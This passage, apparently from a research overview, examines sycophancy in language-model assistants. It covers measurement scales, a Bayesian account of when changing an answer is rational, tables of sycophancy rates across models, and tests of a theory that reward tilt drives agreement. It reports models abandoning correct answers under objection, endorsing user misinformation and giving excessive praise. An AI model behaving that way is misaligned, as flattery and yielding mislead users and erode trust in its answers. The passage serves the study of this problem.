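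Measuring social sycophancy, like measuring flattery, depends on judgement. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites the concern that researchers usually leave the scoring to an automated judge that nobody has checked against people's perception of sycophancy. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, offer a measure validated by the methods psychologists use for questionnaires. With a common scale, researchers could estimate a reward's tilt towards social sycophancy, but the theory would have to treat the distinction between agreeing and correcting as a matter of degree.

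### Yielding to pressure or learning from the user?

A model can be right to change its answer after a user objects. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a prompt designed to induce sycophancy may contain real evidence that would lead a rational model to change its mind. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. A user who chooses correctly between the two 70% of the time says it is B. The chance of B is now 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or 61%, so the model should switch. If the model had been 95% sure of A, the chance of B would rise only from 5% to 11%, and the model should keep its answer.

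A model that updated rationally would therefore give up loosely held answers much more often than firmly held ones. *Locating Sycophancy* found that when the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This makes rational updating an unlikely explanation for much of their yielding.

The finding also makes one of Shapira and colleagues' results less reassuring to developers. They found that preference training barely affects a base policy that stays confident after the user has spoken. But if an objection overturns confident and uncertain answers equally often, confidence in the original answer gives little protection.

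### How often assistants are sycophantic

Published rates of sycophancy vary with the behaviour measured and the test used. The table's figures for excessive praise, repeated from the first chapter, come from more recent assistants than its other figures.

| What researchers counted | Systems | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with misinformation supplied by the user | Qwen3-30B | 49.8% of answers |
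| Changed answers after a bare "are you sure?" | Average over ten models and seven tasks | 46% |
| Correct answers abandoned after an objection | Three open models after preference training | 45.1% to 63.8% |
| Excessive praise | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% of responses |
| Excessive praise | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% of responses |

The first figure comes from Vennemeyer and colleagues' test on questions that often attract misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver's airport. They did not exclude questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so some of the agreement may reflect ignorance. The 46%, which *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites from earlier work, includes every change of answer, including corrections of wrong answers.

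The same paper also cites a study in which phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the measured rate of sycophancy. It examines SycEval, a benchmark that varies both the timing and strength of the user's objection at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Comparing two assistants therefore requires giving both the same questions in the same words. None of these figures estimates how often an assistant endorses a false belief in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts likely to produce the behaviour.

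The table below compares the theory's main predictions with the evidence so far.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation raises agreement where the reward favours it and lowers it elsewhere | Best-of-N selection on prompts sorted by tilt | Correct in both groups, with small open reward models |
| Reinforcement learning moves agreement in the direction of the tilt | Comparison of a PPO-trained model with its starting model | Agreement rose, but the model probably learned from a reward whose tilt the researchers hadn't measured |
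| A bias in evaluators' choices produces the tilt | Comparison of people's choices between agreeing and correcting answers with the reward fitted to them | Not part of Shapira and colleagues' experiments |
| Preference training can lower agreement as well as raise it | Measurement of three open models before and after preference training | Yielding to objections rose in one model and fell in two; their reward tilts are unknown |
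| More weight on a signal that favours agreement increases sycophancy | GPT-4o update | Sycophancy increased, but several things changed at once and OpenAI gave no rates |
| The base rate, rewards and optimisation strength determine the size of the change | Forecast of a rate, followed by measurement | Shapira and colleagues tested direction only; OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o lack the necessary numbers |
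| Preference training barely changes a model that stays confident after the user speaks | Comparison of firmly and loosely held answers after an objection | Most post-trained models gave up both equally often, so confidence on neutral questions is a poor guide |
| Each form of sycophancy changes according to its own relation to the reward | Steering of separate behaviours inside models | Agreement and praise can change separately; facts and opinions are distinct in one model and closely linked in another |
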